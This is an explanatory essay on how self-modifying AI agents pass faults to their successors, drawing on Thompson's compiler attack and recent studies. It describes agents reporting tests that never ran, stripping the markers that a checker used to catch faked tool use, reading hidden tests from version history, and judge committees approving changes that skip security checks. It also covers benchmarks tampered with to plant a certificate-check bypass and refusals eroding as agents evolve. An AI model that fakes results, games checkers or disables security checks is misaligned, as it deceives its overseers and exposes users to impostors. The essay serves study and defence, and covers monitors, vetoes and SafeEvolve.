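An agent that writes its own successor can pass on its faults along with its improvements. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in which correcting a compiler's source code could not remove the fault.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler turns the source code people write into machine code that a computer can run. It is itself a program, so programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, summarise how Thompson's attack exploits this. The attacker adds two rules to a compiler:

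1. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these rules.

The attacker compiles this altered compiler once and then restores the original source code. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will now find nothing wrong, because the fault exists only in the machine code. But they have to use the existing compiler to build a new one from that clean source, and rule 2 puts both rules back. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

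An agent that writes its successor has the same role as Thompson's compiler. Its faults are easier to see than Thompson's, because its scaffold is text that people can read. They also need no equivalent of rule 2, which puts the fault back each time the compiler is rebuilt from source, because a child agent starts as a copy of its parent and keeps whatever the parent does not edit. A fault inside the language model would be closer to Thompson's, since reading the scaffold would not reveal it, but the agents discussed here leave the model unchanged.

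### What tampered benchmarks did to three agents

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could plant a lasting fault in a self-modifying agent without access to its code or language model. The outsider controlled only the benchmark that the agent used to measure its progress. An outsider could gain this control if a team downloaded a benchmark that the outsider had published or altered for the purpose.

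The main experiments concerned certificate checks, which confirm that a program has reached the real website. A program that skips this check will accept an impostor, who can then read or change the data. Roesner and Kohno let the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents improve themselves on benchmarks that rewarded code with this flaw. After 4 to 12 generations, they gave an evolved agent from each run ten tasks, three times each. The tasks involved fetching web pages and gave no reason to skip the check.

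Each figure in the table is the number of flawed solutions out of 30 for one run.

| Agent | Language model | After tampered benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not reported |
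| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

In the successful runs, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a tool that produced ready-made code without the check, and the other two agents added instructions to their own prompts. Some of these instructions looked reasonable. One told the agent to provide a way to skip the check "when needed", but the model then skipped the check in every solution.

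The attack did not work on the Darwin Gödel Machine as released. The developers' prompt tells the agent to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the agent never produced the kind of tool the attack required. Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. The developers had wanted to prevent overfitting, in which a system adapts too closely to its test, and the protection against tampering was apparently accidental.

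The results also depended on the language model. With gpt-oss-120b, one of the two runs produced a tool that skipped the check by default, but the agent never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote one tool that looked for valid certificates and another that skipped the check only on request. The same model showed no such resistance in the other two agents, so a model's resistance in one scaffold does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

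The flaw also appeared in larger tasks where fetching a page was incidental, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's location. Contaminated agents produced flawed code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts, depending on the agent and the wording, while the original agents never did. Other flaws spread less reliably. A hidden way to extract a whole set of records appeared in 12 of 30 solutions in one run and in none of the other runs that Roesner and Kohno tested on neutral tasks. Agents that learned to skip a check on digital signatures skipped it in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions.

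These experiments show that the attack is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed. One agent's thirty solutions all come from the same tool or instruction, so they are not independent tests, and each combination of agent and model had only one or two runs. The benchmarks also contained no ordinary tasks, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few tampered tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect.

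### What later training removed

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it keep improving itself on four different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were flawed afterwards.

| Benchmark for the later generations | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tampered one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
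| A clean version of it | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One made to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had almost no effect. Its tasks no longer rewarded the flaw, but an agent that skipped the check could still pass them.

The security benchmark's failure is more worrying because Roesner and Kohno had added a certificate task to it. That task did not mention secure web connections, and without this cue the agents used the faulty tool or instruction only some of the time. They passed about half the time with the fault still in place, so there was little pressure to remove it. The fault returned on the neutral tasks, which contained the cue.

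Only the benchmark designed to target this particular flaw helped, and a defender would have to know about the flaw already to write it. The results were mixed. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder version that applied only when a task explicitly called for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, safe tool but kept the old one and still sometimes used it.

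The Self-Improving Coding Agent also has a committee of three language-model judges that reviews every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three judges supported skipping the check everywhere and objected only to the proposal's complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee asked for simpler wording, and the instruction remained unchanged.

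### A perfect score for removing the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine has also cheated on a test without any outside interference. Zhang and colleagues found that when its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was working with very long text, it sometimes faked tool use by writing out a command and a plausible result without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later relied on such fake records as evidence that its changes worked.

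The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could cure this fault. They gave each agent up to 2 points on each of three programming tasks and averaged the results. An agent earned the first point if its records contained no invented tool use, and could then earn the second by using real tools throughout. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

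One agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2.0, partly by deleting invented results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but the model still invented tool use. The agent had removed the markers that the test used to detect these inventions, despite explicit instructions not to.

The checking program was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the agents could edit the scaffold, which included the code that produced the markers. Hiding a checking program gives little protection if the system under test controls what the program checks. The researchers found the cheat by reading the recorded changes. Selection by score alone would have favored this agent most as a parent for the next generation.

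Roesner and Kohno discovered a similar weakness in Hyperagents. Each task folder given to the agent still held the hidden tests and the reference solution in its version history, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. Nobody has shown that the older models in the published Polyglot experiments used the leak, but a stronger model may exploit a fault in a test that a weaker one never found.

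### Safety can decline without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call misevolution, harm that arises as agents improve themselves in ordinary ways. They examined changes to an agent's language model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to handle a task).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to raise its score on a programming benchmark. The researchers gave both agents requests for harmful code before and after these changes. The last column shows the effect of adding a short safety instruction. The percentages for refusing and complying do not add up to 100 because an agent can also attempt a harmful request and fail.

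| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow made three independent attempts at each task and combined them, much like one of the improvements the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself. Although this looked harmless, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

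Another experiment simulated a customer service agent over 100 conversations. Its behaviour remained stable until about the sixtieth, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. An operator who checked the agent after 50 conversations would have found nothing wrong. When language models retrained themselves on tasks they had generated, safety declined gradually rather than suddenly, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

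This evidence varies in strength. The largest memory test covered 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance, but the researchers wrote the agent's past experiences by hand. Given these memories, leading models often chose whatever had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the customer or the business. None did so without the memories. The test shows that misleading memories can cause harm, but not how often an agent would form them by itself.

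Later studies support part of the finding. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could modify themselves with matching ones that could not. The self-modifying assistants had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the others had 833 (24 per cent). For example, one assistant rewrote a tool that had hidden private details by default so that it hid them only on request. In another comparison, the self-modifying assistants failed 316 of 720 tests and the others failed none, but a program had found those cases by searching for ones where only the self-modifying assistant failed. The same search generated the tasks for the first comparison, so the 8-point gap may also be larger than it would be in everyday use.

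A result in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the claim. The paper studies agents that save successful procedures as skills. In its example, a user asks an agent to set up a program that sends a file of private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends the file again.

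Researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on a mixture of harmful and ordinary tasks, then cleared everything except the saved skills and set three new ordinary tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm. On average, harm occurred in 13.1 per cent of the new tasks. This fell to 1.5 per cent when the researchers replaced the earlier harmful tasks with ordinary ones, so most of the harm came from bad examples that the agents had kept.

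*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless records of completed actions made an agent more likely to act in settings where it should have refused. For instance, a record of lighting something safely could encourage the agent to start a fire in a home.

### Selection and faults the test ignores

The same mechanism can explain a planted flaw, a cheat and a gradual decline. Selection keeps whatever helps an agent pass the test, and its effect on a fault depends on how the fault changes the score:

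- If the test rewards the fault, agents with it have more descendants, and an agent that repairs it loses points.
- If the test ignores the fault, only an accidental edit will remove it.
- If the test penalises the fault, agents without it gain an advantage and can replace the others.

If each new generation has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally deleting a fault that does not affect its test score, the fault has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of surviving ten generations. The contaminated agents on the clean benchmark were in roughly this situation. The security benchmark was meant to penalise the fault, but did so too rarely to have much effect.

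Most benchmarks measure only whether an agent completes its tasks, so they often miss safety. A habit of refusing harmful requests doesn't raise an agent's score on a programming test, so the agent can lose the habit without scoring lower. The habit may even lower the score if it also makes the agent hesitate over legitimate work. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "selective amplification" for evaluation that systematically rewards capability over safety.

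### How far this applies to emergent software

The controller of the REX web server cannot write a new flaw into a component, but its metric still determines which components stay in use. Suppose the pool held two components for fetching pages from other sites, and one skipped the certificate check. The one that skipped the check would probably be slightly faster, so a controller that measured only response time would eventually select it.

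This fault would be much easier to remove than one in a self-modifying agent. An engineer could delete the faulty component from the pool and have the controller switch to another assembly. The controller's estimates for that component would then have no effect, and no other component would contain a copy of its code.

The data might be harder to clean, because a faulty cache could pass wrong pages to its replacement. The server could then keep sending them even though every running component was correct. Engineers would have to clear the cached pages as well as replace the cache.

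Thompson's problem becomes more relevant once the system writes its own parts. With genetic improvement, deleting a faulty component would not remove variants that had inherited its lines of code. In SelfEvolve, deleting a faulty function would break newer functions that call it.

### Which defences helped

Adding a safety instruction is easy, but it never restored the original level of safety in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. Retraining a model on safety examples raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. Mentioning security in the task did not reliably help either. One contaminated version of Hyperagents still skipped the certificate check when the function it had to write was called "secure_fetch".

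Roesner and Kohno added a fourth judge to the Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee and told it to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, the judge approved skipping the check because the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark, and half of the solutions to the neutral tasks were flawed. In the next generation, it rejected this reasoning, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment, but it shows why a reviewer should not weigh security against the score. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the software enforces regardless of benchmark results, though they did not test one.

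Mao and colleagues tried a more thorough defence called SafeEvolve. One language model marks unsafe passages in each new skill, and another removes or narrows only those passages. If harm occurs later, the system counts it against every skill the agent was using and eventually retires skills with a bad record. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a repaired skill is still useful. The table gives averages for one agent with two learning methods.

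| Defence | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where managing skills more carefully removed most of the harm without any information about safety, and the agent completed more work. The safety checks reduced harm further but also reduced useful work. The differences between the last three rows are small in absolute terms, with 12, 6 and 8 harmful results out of 150 (75 new tasks for each method).

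Das and colleagues instead had a program monitor one model's written reasoning before the model acted. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harm from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of the harm from changed tools and skills. An agent's reasoning can look normal when the fault is inside the tool it calls, as it was in the contaminated Darwin Gödel Machine.

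Ordinary code review should work better for such tools. Roesner and Kohno expect standard security scanners to find the missing certificate check easily, because the contaminated agents disabled it openly, but the scanners might miss a subtler flaw.

Once someone finds a fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an operator can go back through the archive to the last ancestor without it, but this loses all later improvements. The operator also has to remove the agents that have the fault, or they may become parents again.
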